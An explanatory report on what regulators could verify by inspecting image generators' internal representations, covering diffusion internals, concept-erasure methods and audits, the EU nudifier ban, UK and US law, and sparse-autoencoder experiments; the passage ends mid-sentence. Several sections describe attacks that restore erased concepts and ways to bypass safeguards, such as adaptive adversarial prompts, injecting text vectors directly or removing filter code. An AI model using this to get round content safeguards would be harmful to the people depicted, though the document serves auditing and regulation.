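# What regulators could verify about image generators by inspecting their internal representations

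## How an image generator works inside, and what can be inspected

An image generator is a computer model that makes or edits pictures from a written description or from other pictures. Its provider is the company that develops it and puts it on the market. Providers tell regulators and courts, for instance, that a model cannot produce sexual pictures of real people or of children, or that it holds no copies of the works in its training data. The usual way to test such a claim is to look at the pictures the model produces. An inspector with enough access can also examine the numbers that make up the model and the patterns of numbers that arise in it while it works on a picture. Those patterns are called its internal representations.

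What an inspector could learn from an image generator's internal representations depends on the model's design. Researchers have done much of their work on latent diffusion models. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design, and Stable Diffusion, a family of models that anyone can download, uses it.

### From noise to picture

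A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, a program adds varying amounts of random noise to pictures, and the network has to estimate that noise. The trained network can then start from pure noise and remove some of it at each of a few dozen steps until a picture remains. Doing this on pixels is slow. Rombach and colleagues note that the most powerful pixel-based models often took hundreds of days of processor time to train, so they worked on a compressed picture instead. An encoder shrinks the picture to a small grid of numbers, called the latent. The diffusion takes place on that grid, and a decoder turns the finished grid back into pixels. In the first version of Stable Diffusion, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels (786,432 colour values) becomes a latent of 64 by 64 cells with four values each, or 16,384 numbers.

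Training adjusts the network so as to make one quantity small:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{E}(x),\,y,\,\epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1),\,t}\Big[\,\big\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\,t,\,\tau_\theta(y))\big\rVert_2^2\,\Big]$$

Let $x$ be a training picture of a dog on a beach and $y$ its caption. The encoder $\mathcal{E}$ turns the picture into a latent. The program draws noise $\epsilon$ from the standard bell curve, $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, picks a step number $t$ at random, and mixes the amount of noise set for that step into the latent, which gives $z_t$. A text encoder $\tau_\theta$ turns the caption into vectors, which are lists of numbers. The denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$ estimates the noise from the noisy latent, the step number and the text vectors. The double bars stand for the sum of the squared differences between the true noise and the estimate. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many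 pictures, captions, draws of noise and step numbers, and $\theta$ stands for the networks' adjustable numbers, called weights.

The trained network can draw a subject because certain weights made the average error smaller. The formula has no term for dogs, nudity or anybody's painting style, and the weights aren't labeled by subject, so an inspector has to find out by experiment which weights serve which subject.

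The text enters the denoiser through layers of cross-attention. At every position in the grid, such a layer calculates

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where the queries $Q$ come from the picture in progress and the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the text vectors, each by way of its own matrix of weights ($d$ is the length of a query, and dividing by its root keeps the scores in a workable range). The layer compares the query at a position with the key of each word, converts the matches into shares that add up to one, and blends the words' values in those proportions. Self-attention is the same calculation with other positions in the picture taking the place of the words. It keeps the picture coherent, so that the two wheels of a bicycle match, and it receives no text directly.

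### One prompt, followed through

The text encoder in the first version of Stable Diffusion pads a prompt such as "a red bicycle against a brick wall" to 77 positions and produces a vector of 768 numbers for each position. An inspector can save all 59,136 numbers, which are the same on every run because they depend only on the prompt.

Next the program uses a seed to fill a latent with 16,384 random numbers. An inspector who records the seed and the settings can repeat the run later. At each step, the inspector can save the latent that goes into the denoiser, the noise estimate that comes out, and the output of every layer in between. The cross-attention shares are the easiest of these to look at. In the finest layers, the word "bicycle" has a share at each of the 64 by 64 positions, and plotting these shares gives a rough map of where in the picture the word has an effect. The self-attention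 outputs are harder to interpret because they consist of hundreds of numbers per position with no word attached.

Most software runs the denoiser twice per step, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and amplifies the difference between the two estimates. This technique, called guidance, pushes the image closer to the prompt. An inspector can record both estimates, and the difference between them directly measures what the prompt contributes at that step. After the last step, the decoder turns the latent into a 512 by 512 pixel image, which is all an ordinary user sees of the process.

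### Weights, activations, features and probes

Weights are fixed once training ends, so they are the same for every picture. Developers publish them when they release a model for download. Activations are the numbers the network computes from the weights and a particular input. They change with the prompt, the seed and the step, and disappear after the run unless somebody saves them.

A single activation seldom corresponds to anything a person would recognise, so researchers look for features. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that responds to one recognisable thing, such as a face or a painting style. A direction here is a weighted sum, in which each activation is multiplied by a set number and the results are added. For a face direction, the total is high where the network is drawing a face and low elsewhere.

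A linear probe finds such a sum. The researcher collects activations and labels for a property, then fits the multipliers that best predict the labels. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, did this for the layout of a scene. They generated 1,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion in 15 steps each and kept the 617 that were suitable. Other software supplied the labels by marking which pixels belonged to the main object and how far away each part of the scene was. They then fitted separate probes to the output of each of the 16 self-attention layers at each of the 15 steps, using 246 pictures for fitting and 371 for testing.

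At the last step, the probes' outlines of the main object had an average overlap score of 0.85 with the labels, where 1 is a perfect match. With so many activations to draw on, a probe can find a pattern by luck, so Chen and colleagues repeated the exercise on a network with random weights, and the best score was 0.30. The probes could already trace the main object by the second step, when the decoded picture still looked like noise to a human viewer and a specialised object detector found nothing in it.

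A good probe score shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, the researchers kept the prompt and starting noise the same and altered the activations during the first five steps until the probe placed the object somewhere else. They then let the run finish. The objects in the finished pictures tended to move to the new place, with a median overlap with the intended position of 0.69, against 0.46 for a baseline. An inspector who relies on a probe needs the same two checks, the random network and the intervention, before treating its reading as evidence of how the model works. A probe also finds only what somebody has labelled. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a short list of features, needs no labels at the start, but somebody still has to work out what each feature responds to.

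### How developers erase a concept

Concept erasure, or concept unlearning, means editing a trained model so that it stops producing a given thing. Safeguards also include removing pictures from the training data and placing filters around the model in use. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, sort erasure methods into fine-tuning, closed-form edits, and interventions while the model runs. Pruning is a useful fourth category.

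Fine-tuning is further training with a new goal. The method ESD trains the denoiser until its estimate for a prompt such as "Van Gogh" points away from Van Gogh. One variant changes many of the denoiser's weights, and another changes only the cross-attention layers. A blunter method, gradient ascent, reverses the training objective so that the network gets worse at pictures of the concept. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) describes these methods and a third, the task vector, which involves training a copy of the model to be better at the concept, recording how its weights moved, and moving the original's weights the opposite way.

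A closed-form edit needs no training. It solves an equation for new weights, usually for the matrices that produce the keys and values in cross-attention, and *CRCE* (2025) describes the general approach as a least-squares problem. In a simple version, the new matrix $W$ is the one that minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert Wc_i - v\rVert^2+\sum_r \lVert Wc_r - W_0c_r\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W-W_0\rVert^2$$

Here $W_0$ is the old matrix, each $c_i$ is the text vector of a concept to erase, and $v$ is a harmless output, such as the output for an empty prompt. Each $c_r$ is the vector of a word that should keep working as before, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the edit keeps the matrix close to its old values. After the edit, the erased word has roughly the same effect as no word.

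The edit is quick and changes only a small part of the network. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the key and value matrices of cross-attention hold 2.23% of the denoiser's weights in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 13.27% in its larger successor, SDXL. An inspector who has both the original and the edited weights can subtract one set from the other to see exactly which weights changed. If only those matrices changed, the rest of the denoiser, including its self-attention layers, is the same as before.

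Pruning removes the neurons that respond most to an unwanted concept, and ConceptPrune does this without retraining. Run-time methods leave the weights unchanged. Some steer each denoising step away from unwanted content, and others find the features that belong to a concept and suppress them as the image forms. The weakness of run-time methods for a regulator is that anyone who has the weights can run the model without them.

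Lu and colleagues draw another distinction, which applies across these families. An edit may teach the model to steer away from a concept while leaving its ability to draw it intact (guidance-based avoidance), or it may suppress the ability itself (destruction-based removal). Both can produce the same innocent picture from the same prompt. A provider that says its model "cannot" produce something is claiming removal, so a test of that claim must distinguish removal from avoidance.

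### Three levels of looking

Deng and colleagues divide tests of erasure by where they look: at outputs, at attacks, and at representations.

An output-level test gives the model a fixed set of prompts and has a classifier, or a person, check the pictures for the concept. Providers publish similar tests of whole services, which combine the generator with filters. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) reports results for prompts written to draw out sexual pictures that break the company's rules. With one of its two models, the system blocked 89.1% of the prompts, produced an acceptable picture for 10.4%, and showed a violating picture for 0.52%. These figures do not separate requests that the filters refused in advance from pictures that they stopped afterwards, so they do not show what somebody could make the model produce without the filters.

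In an attack-level test, somebody searches for inputs that bring the concept back. The search may run over ordinary words, nonsense strings or the text vectors themselves. The standard measure is the attack success rate, which Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026), in *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write as

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}(c)|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal{A}(c)}D\big(f_{\theta'}(p)\big)$$

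$\mathcal{A}(c)$ is the set of adversarial prompts aimed at concept $c$, and $|\mathcal{A}(c)|$ is their number. $f_{\theta'}(p)$ is the image the edited model makes from prompt $p$, and $D$ is a detector that outputs 1 if the concept appears in the image and 0 otherwise. If 30 out of 1,000 prompts produce the concept, the rate is 3%.

The number means little without the details of the search. A static search prepares its prompts without using the edited model. An adaptive search uses the edited model's weights to calculate how to improve each prompt, which requires white-box access, meaning permission to read and run the weights and activations. (Black-box access allows only inputs and outputs.) The number of attempts also matters. When Mansi and colleagues raised it from 100 to 10,000 against one model with a closed-form edit, the average rate rose from 0% to 65%. A low rate is evidence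 about the particular searches behind it, so a provider that quotes one should state how long those searches ran and what access they had.

A representation-level audit bypasses the prompt and checks whether the network can still build the concept. In Deng and colleagues' protocol, called partial diffusion, the auditor places a latent that already contains traces of the concept into the edited network at an intermediate step, then scores how fully the network reconstructs the concept. Lu and colleagues run a similar test in which the original model carries out the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps and the edited model completes the rest. They also cover part of a finished picture and have the edited model fill the gap. If an edit has cut only the link between a word and a picture, tests like these can reveal that the network is still able to produce the concept.

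An edited model that can finish a nearly complete image of a golf ball may still be unable to generate one from scratch. Chen and colleagues' probes could trace the main object by the second of 15 steps, so a half-finished latent may already contain much of the information the model needs. Lu and colleagues report the unedited model's results for comparison. A model trained without the concept from the start would be a more informative comparison, because it would show how much any competent denoiser can fill in.

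### Generators with other designs

Several of the most widely used generators in 2026 use a different design or an undisclosed one. OpenAI (2025) described GPT-4o's image generation as autoregressive, unlike DALL·E, its earlier diffusion model. An autoregressive generator cuts a picture into units called tokens and predicts them in sequence, much as a language model predicts words. OpenAI declined to say whether the later Images 2.0 uses diffusion, autoregression or a mixture, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026). The system card for version 2.5 covers training data and filters but not architecture. The current version is 2.6, and OpenAI reports in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) that people make 4 billion pictures a week with its image tools. Google discloses little more. The architecture entry in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*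 model card names the language model the generator is built on and refers readers to that model's card.

Open models vary widely in design. Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 (2025) works much like the generator described above. It still turns noise into a picture in a latent space, but it does so with a transformer (the type of network behind language models) and uses a 24-billion-parameter vision-language model to interpret the prompt. Its training method is flow matching, in which the network predicts the direction from noise towards a picture instead of the noise itself. NVIDIA's *NL Diffusion Image* (2026) starts from hidden tokens and uncovers them in stages. Other systems combine text and pictures in a single model. *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) describes one widely used approach, in which the model handles text in sequence and forms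 each picture by flow matching.

All of these have weights and activations, so an inspector can fit probes to any of them. Tests that depend on particular components work on only some of them. Many transformer designs process text and picture in the same attention layers, so they have no separate cross-attention matrices to edit or compare. Partial diffusion needs an unfinished noisy picture, which flow-matching models have. Deng and colleagues include one such model, FLUX.1, the predecessor of FLUX.2, in their experiments. A purely autoregressive model has only an unfinished row of tokens, so an auditor would have to design a different test around those tokens.

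Inspectors can also examine the wrong part of a mixed design. *Unified Multimodal Autoregressive Modeling with Shared Context-Visual Tokenizer is Key to Unification* (2026) presents a system in which an autoregressive network determines the picture's content and structure, and a diffusion network that receives no text renders it. An inspector who examined only the diffusion network would miss where the content is determined. For OpenAI's or Google's current products, an outside inspector would need the provider to disclose the architecture before choosing a test.

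## What the law asks a provider to show

Providers make four kinds of claim about image generators: that prohibited material was not in the training data, that the model lacks a capability, that an adequate safeguard is in place, and that the model contains no copy of a work. These claims concern different kinds of fact, so evidence that settles one may not settle the others. The laws on sexual deepfakes and child abuse imagery also differ in which claims are relevant.

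### Four kinds of claim

If a provider claims that it trained on no sexual pictures of children, the best evidence is the dataset, together with records of what the provider removed and when. The model's weights are a poor record of what it was trained on. Even if the claim is true, the model may still be able to produce such pictures, because it can learn what children look like from some pictures and what nudity looks like from others.

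"The model cannot produce such pictures" is a claim about capability, or what somebody could make the model produce, rather than what a service built on it does produce. Tests that yield only harmless pictures cannot prove this claim, because it covers every input anyone might try and a single counterexample would refute it. Further training can teach a generator nearly anything, so a provider should state whether the claim covers only ordinary prompts, also inputs that an attacker has optimised against the weights, or retraining as well.

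A provider's claim that it has "adequate safeguards" covers the whole system, including the filters around the model. Whether safeguards are adequate is a judgement that depends on what users are likely to try and on what other providers manage to prevent. A filter that was adequate in January may be inadequate in June because somebody has published a way around it, even if the model's weights have not changed.

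A provider might claim that its model's weights hold no copy of a particular photograph. Researchers can test whether the model reproduces the photograph nearly exactly, but copyright law determines whether weights that can do so count as a copy.

Some of these claims support others. If a photograph was never in the training data, the model has no copy of it, and a model that lacks a capability needs no safeguard against it. These inferences do not work in reverse. For example, a filter can work perfectly even when the model is capable of producing what the filter blocks. Concept erasure can support either a capability claim or a safeguard claim. A provider that says erasure removed an ability has to show that the model is not merely avoiding the concept, but it has less to prove if it presents erasure as one safeguard among several.

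### The EU prohibition

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* added two entries to the list of prohibited practices in Article 5 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Both have applied since 2 December 2026. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, notes that the European Commission's November 2025 proposal contained no such ban. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, introduced one in March 2026, and the European Parliament added an equivalent.

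Point (ba) covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activities, without the person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material. It makes an exception where national law recognises a right to create the material, and recital 13 extends this to testing whether a system complies with the ban. (Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law. They guide its interpretation but have no binding force of their own.)

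A new paragraph, 1a, limits both points. It prohibits a provider from putting such a system on the market in only two situations. In one, producing the material is the system's intended purpose. In the other, the system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification", and the system also lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent that outcome reliably and to correct misuse. In symbols, the prohibition applies when

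$$I \lor (F \land \lnot S)$$

where $I$ stands for an intended purpose of producing the material, $F$ for a foreseeable and reproducible outcome, and $S$ for adequate safeguards. The signs $\lor$, $\land$ and $\lnot$ mean "or", "and" and "not".

Most websites that offer to undress people in photographs fall under $I$. An authority can establish their purpose from their advertising, without inspecting the model. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most-visited sites were still reachable in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban began. At least two of the sites sent photographs to a model they labelled Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The websites' purpose would be the same whatever an inspector found inside Qwen.

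For a general image generator, the dispute will be about $F$ and $S$. Koever (2026) points out in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that the ban covers general generators and chatbots as well as specialised apps. In the largest scandal before the ban was adopted, early in 2026, users of Grok, a general chatbot built into the social network X, made large numbers of sexual deepfakes, including some of children.

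A provider of a general generator can comply either by showing that the material is not a foreseeable and reproducible outcome, or by accepting that it is and showing that the safeguards are adequate. The first way may involve a capability claim, and the second is a safeguard claim.

### Capability is allowed

Under Recital 12, the prohibition "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate such material. Finding that a network can still draw a naked body therefore does not establish a breach, and a provider does not have to remove this ability before selling the system. If the ability were absent, though, that would be enough to defeat $F$, and there would be no need to consider safeguards.

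The recital's examples of safeguards include data cleaning, refusal training, controls on prompts and outputs, content filters, restrictions on use, detection of abuse, and procedures for reporting and removing material. Data cleaning and refusal training affect the weights. Most of the other measures operate around the model, so inspecting its activations would not reveal them. Concept erasure is not among the examples, but the list is open-ended, and an edit that makes a model worse at producing the prohibited material would seem to qualify.

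Under recital 12, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material in each specific case. This is softer than Article 5, which requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" it. If a system still occasionally produces a prohibited picture, the provider will presumably cite the recital and the authority will cite the article. OpenAI's system card reports that 0.52% of test prompts produced violating pictures, but neither provision sets a numerical threshold for judging such a result, and the card's categories do not match the legal definitions.

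"Demonstrably" suggests that a provider needs to show evidence that its measures work, not just list them. The evidence has to account for foreseeable misuse, including ways around the safeguards that need no "significant technical modification". An attack that uses only strange wording clearly fits, because the attacker modifies nothing. The length of a provider's search for attacks is therefore legally relevant. A provider that reports only a short search, like the one that found nothing in Mansi and colleagues' experiment, gives little evidence of what a persistent user could do.

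Retraining a model on new pictures looks like a significant modification, while deleting the line of code that calls a filter does not. The representation-level audit, in which the auditor supplies a half-finished picture, falls between the two and is harder to classify. An ordinary user of a closed service may have no way to supply such a picture, but common software for Stable Diffusion includes a similar editing tool that adds noise to the user's own picture and has the model finish it. The same audit result could therefore describe foreseeable misuse of a downloadable model but only a remote possibility for a hosted one.

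"Reproducible" is similarly ambiguous, and the regulation does not define it. A picture that appears once in 10,000 attempts is technically reproducible if somebody saves the prompt, seed and settings. A lawyer might expect the word to mean that other users could obtain such pictures without extraordinary luck. The second reading fits better beside "reasonably foreseeable".

Guidance on these points is still in draft. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, a press release of 2 December 2026, announced draft guidelines on the new bans and invited comments until 8 January 2027. The final version will not bind the courts. The Commission describes its existing guidelines on prohibited practices as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

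Under EU law, regulators can also use internal evidence to check whether a provider has told the truth. A company may tell an authority that its model "cannot" produce nudity, even though describing its filters would have been enough to comply. If an inspector then shows that the model can, this does not establish a breach of Article 5, but the AI Act separately allows fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover for incorrect or misleading answers to an authority's request. The maximum fine for breaching Article 5 itself is €35 million or 7%. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and national authorities supervise most of the rest.

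### Facts that are not inside the model

Much of what makes an intimate picture unlawful under point (ba) is not represented in the network. Consent depends on facts outside the network, and so, in large part, does identity. Two pictures and the activations behind them may be identical even though the person shown in one agreed and the person shown in the other did not. A feature that responds to faces does not reveal whether a face belongs to a living person or is invented, and an editing service receives the victim's face from the user along with the request.

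An inspector can look for the abilities a model needs to produce prohibited images, such as drawing realistic nudity or keeping a face recognisable while changing the body. But these abilities also have lawful uses. Recital 12 leaves room for pictures of people who do not exist, for non-realistic artistic nudes, and for medical and clothing try-on applications that expose no intimate parts or have the person's consent. Paragraph 1b excludes from the prohibition edits that neither increase the exposure of intimate parts nor change the nature of a sexual act, such as replacing the background of an existing nude photograph. A network may use many of the same features to produce permitted and prohibited pictures.

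If a provider intends its system to make intimate pictures of real people with their consent, recital 12 calls for a way to collect that consent reliably and demonstrate it. Mantzarlis found that nudifier sites mostly rely on checkboxes and pop-up warnings. A ticked box records the user's claim but provides no evidence that the person in the photograph agreed.

Point (bb) is easier to connect to a model's contents because it does not depend on consent. An inspector would still have to show that the network can combine sexual content with a child's appearance. The inspector could not test this by generating examples, because making them may itself be a crime.

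### Open models and the people who change them

Once a provider publishes a model's weights, it can no longer watch how people use them or repair every copy. Recital 12 takes account of this by requiring a provider whose safeguards are bypassed to take corrective measures that are reasonable for the system and the way it was released. It specifically mentions open-source releases. Providers that keep control through a website or platform can do more, such as tracking misuse.

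Koever reports that AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, warned against making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse by others. The group argues that this would paralyse independent research and leave the market to the few large companies that already dominate it. The opposing argument is that a safeguard any downloader can switch off does not protect anyone from people who want to switch it off. The final rules divide the responsibility. Koever explains that someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, is responsible for the result as a new system.

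That division gives a comparison of weights some legal value. If the original developer's published weights include an edit to prevent nudity and the version behind a website lacks it, an inspector with both files can locate the difference. The inspector cannot tell from the files who made the change, but can show that the website is not running the model the developer released.

The ban also treats deployers differently from providers. The AI Act defines a deployer as anyone who uses a system other than for personal, non-professional activity, and the ban applies to deployers only if their purpose is to make the prohibited material. Internal representations don't help establish a deployer's purpose, and prompts and account records are much better evidence of it.

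### The UK offence

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* bans tools intended for creating child sexual abuse (CSA) images. Sections 72, 73 and 74 create parallel offences for England and Wales, Northern Ireland and Scotland. It is an offence to make or adapt a thing "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation ...", or to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing that somebody "made or adapted" for that use. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service, so the definition can cover a file of weights as well as a website. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

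The official text on 25 August 2026 marked all three sections as prospective, meaning the offences were not yet in force. The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April, and the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) gave 29 June as the date it would take effect, but these sections did not come into force then.

Unlike the EU regulation, the UK offence has no test of foreseeable output and does not mention adequate safeguards. If a company releases a general image generator without filters, and users find that it readily produces abuse images, the EU ban would probably apply, because the output is foreseeable and nothing prevents it. The UK offence fits less well, since the company made the model to produce pictures in general. A prosecutor might argue that the model "facilitates" the creation of abuse images, but the words "made or adapted for use" still appear to require a connection to that purpose.

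If a man trains an open model further on abuse images and keeps it on his own computer, he has adapted the model for the prohibited use and possesses it, which is the conduct the UK sections describe. The EU ban does not apply to him as a provider, because he has put nothing on the market, or as a deployer, because his use is private.

For the UK offence, the useful internal evidence is evidence that someone adapted the model. Comparing the seized weights with the original ones shows whether and where the model was changed, but not why. To establish the purpose, an investigator would also need to find out what the change made the model better at, or find the training pictures. A test showing only that the model can produce abuse images would not distinguish the man's adapted model from a general one with the same ability.

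Liability also depends on what a person knew. Someone charged with possessing or supplying a generator has a defence if they prove that they did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what it was. Another defence protects people who received one without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Internet services that store users' files are not liable if they did not know that a file was such a generator and removed it promptly once they found out. After reading in an inspection report that somebody had adapted one of its files to make abuse images, a site that hosts models could therefore no longer claim that it did not know. Further defences cover criminal investigations, the intelligence agencies and the online safety work of Ofcom, the communications regulator. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* also describes a power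 to permit other organisations to test models.

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds a separate provision for adult nudification tools, covering "purported intimate image generators". The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives guidance to police on these offences. In ordinary usage, "purported" refers to what a maker or seller presents a tool as doing, and an advertisement may be better evidence of that than an examination of the network.

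### US federal law

The main US federal statute on sexual deepfakes, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate pictures, real or computer-made, of identifiable people without their consent, subject to certain conditions. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms that host users' content to remove such pictures within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty. The Act does not require the developer of an image generator to remove a capability, install a safeguard or prove anything about the model's weights. A company that runs both a generator and a social network has the removal duty because it runs the network.

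## Experiments that read features in working models

An inspector who wants to test a capability claim by examining a network's internals has to find out what the network represents. A sparse autoencoder can search more widely than a linear probe because it doesn't need labels. Since 2024, several research groups have trained sparse autoencoders on working image generators and altered the features they found to see how the pictures changed.

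### How a sparse autoencoder works

The input is the set of activations at one position in one layer, often more than a thousand numbers. The autoencoder rewrites the set as a sum of a few entries from a long list, called a dictionary. In the version that most work on image generators uses, the calculation is

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat{x}=b+\sum_i z_i f_i$$

Here $x$ is the vector of activations and $b$ is a learned offset. The encoder, $W_{\text{enc}}$, gives every feature in the dictionary a score. TopK makes the scores sparse by keeping the $k$ highest and setting the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining score $z_i$ by that feature's direction $f_i$ and adds the results to get $\hat{x}$, a reconstruction of $x$. Training adjusts the encoder, the directions and the offset to minimise the reconstruction error, $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$. A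 second, smaller loss term reactivates features that have stopped responding to any input.

Suppose there are two activations, $x=(3.1,\ 3.9)$, and the dictionary has three features with directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. For simplicity, let the offset be zero and let the encoder use the same directions as the decoder. The scores are then 3.1, 3.9 and $0.6\times3.1+0.8\times3.9=4.98$. With $k=1$, the encoder keeps only the third feature. The decoder returns $4.98\times(0.6,\ 0.8)=(2.988,\ 3.984)$, and the squared error is about 0.02. Without the third feature, the best the decoder could return is $(0,\ 3.9)$, with a squared error of 9.61.

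Nothing in this training gives a feature a name. One way to label a feature is to collect the pictures in which it is most active, mark the positions where it responds, and look for what they have in common. A vision-language model can draft the descriptions. Researchers can also start from a concept and search for its features. Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, score feature $i$ for concept $c$ as

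$$\text{score}(i,c)=\frac{\mu_i(c)}{\sum_j\mu_j(c)}-\frac{\mu_i(\neg c)}{\sum_j\mu_j(\neg c)}$$

where $\mu_i(c)$ is the feature's average activation when the concept is present and $\mu_i(\neg c)$ its average when the concept is absent. If a feature accounts for 6% of all feature activity in pictures of dogs and 0.5% in other pictures, its score is 0.055. A high score shows only a correlation, so the label remains a guess until somebody alters the feature and looks at the picture.

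### Adding and subtracting features

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, a fast version of SDXL that needs one to four steps. They ran 1.5 million captions through the model and recorded what four of the 11 blocks that use the caption added to the unfinished image, collecting 384 million activation vectors per block. Their best autoencoders had 5,120 features, of which up to 160 could be active at each position. To switch a feature on or off, they added or subtracted its direction at chosen positions while the model was running.

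For a systematic test, the researchers ran pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as a pig in one and a bunny in the other, from the same starting noise. Segmentation software outlined the animal in each picture. The researchers ranked features by how much more they contributed inside one outline than inside the other, then ran the bunny prompt again while subtracting bunny features and adding pig features. They scored the result on how well it matched the pig prompt and how much it differed from the original picture. A precise edit greatly improves the match while changing the picture only slightly.

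Across 296 pairs in nine categories of edit, the autoencoder's features did better than individual neurons and a simple steering method in every category except deleting an object. In deletion edits, the object often moved to another part of the picture instead. This exception matters to a regulator because deletion is the edit closest to what a provider means when it claims to have removed something. The researchers had checked the pairs by hand and kept only those in which the relevant things were visible and correctly outlined, so the results describe favourable cases.

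The same dictionaries also worked on the ordinary SDXL model over 20 steps, without further training. An inspector might be able to reuse a dictionary on a model closely related to the one it was trained on. Surkov and colleagues trained another dictionary for FLUX Schnell, a transformer model, but report only a few example pictures.

### Suppressing a concept across many steps

A feature that matters early in denoising may be irrelevant later. Cywiński and Deja therefore recorded activations at all 50 steps of a Stable Diffusion 1.5 model that other researchers had tuned on a benchmark of 20 objects and 50 artistic styles. They trained one autoencoder on a block important for objects and another on a block important for styles, and scored the features separately at each step. Many of the top features for dogs responded to recognisable parts such as ears or paws. To suppress a concept, they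 multiplied its features by a negative number wherever those features were more active than average.

The researchers then used classifiers to check the pictures. After they suppressed a style, the classifier failed to recognise it in 95.8% of the pictures that should have shown it, and it still recognised other styles 99.1% of the time. For objects, the figures were 78.8% and 95.5%. In a separate test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the number of exposed body parts, including feet and armpits, that a detector found in pictures from 4,703 prompts fell from 743 to 18.

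A classifier can fail to find a dog in a picture because the dog was removed or because the picture is ruined. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to check for visible damage in pictures generated with SAeUron's object removal. It flagged 57% of them, compared with 2% of the unedited model's pictures. SAeUron had multiplied features by large negative numbers, which pushed many activations outside the range the network normally produces.

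Cassano and colleagues then used the features only to locate the object, and overwrote the activations there with others from elsewhere in the same picture. The share of damaged pictures fell to 16.3%, and the classifier missed the object in 85.4% of pictures, close to the 87.2% they measured for SAeUron. The method worked this well only when they also overwrote a border one position wide. When they replaced just the positions where the features were active, the classifier missed the object in only 49.1% of pictures. The features locate an object well, but information about the object is also present in neighbouring positions, so silencing the features alone can leave much of that information in place.

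### Reading the prompt instead of the picture

*Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (Tian, Nan and colleagues, 2025) presents Interpret-then-Deactivate, a method that reads features in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. It collects the features most active for the words that name a concept, then excludes any that are also active for a list of concepts to keep. The exclusion is necessary because concepts share features. "Nudity" and "person", for example, both involve information about the human body, so switching off every feature linked to nudity could spoil ordinary pictures of people. The method scales down the remaining features and uses the autoencoder's reconstruction error to decide which prompts to alter.

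The researchers targeted 50 celebrities at once. Afterwards, a celebrity detector recognised none of them, but it recognised 100 other celebrities in 89.1% of their pictures, about as often as before. When the researchers targeted nudity, the nudity detector found 18 exposed body parts in images from the same 4,703 prompts. Adversarial prompts still succeeded 12.6% of the time.

These results show that the text encoder, which interprets prompts, has features for particular people and for nudity. They provide little evidence about what the denoiser can draw, because the method leaves the denoiser unchanged. Someone can avoid the altered encoder by feeding text vectors straight into the denoiser or by starting from a photograph. An inspector who finds no trace of a concept in the text encoder therefore still has to examine the denoiser, which makes the picture.

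### Two internal measures of removal

In *Concept Acupuncturist*, Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) used features to guide a permanent edit. They took the public dictionaries that Surkov and colleagues had trained for SDXL Turbo and scored every feature in all four blocks. They targeted the block with the highest-scoring feature and kept every feature in it that scored at least a fifth as high as the top one. They calculated what the block would output with those features multiplied by a negative number, then retrained the block to produce that output by itself, so the finished model needs no autoencoder.

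In one-step generation, a classifier found no nudity in 94.2% of the edited model's pictures for nudity prompts, up from 7.4% before the edit. The share of pictures with no church detected rose from 1.6% to 84.4% for church prompts, but the equivalent share for parachutes rose only from 1.6% to 45.6%. The researchers think the edit worked less well on parachutes because they are harder to break down into a few features.

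They also propose two measures of how precisely an edit changed the network. The Feature Overlap score is

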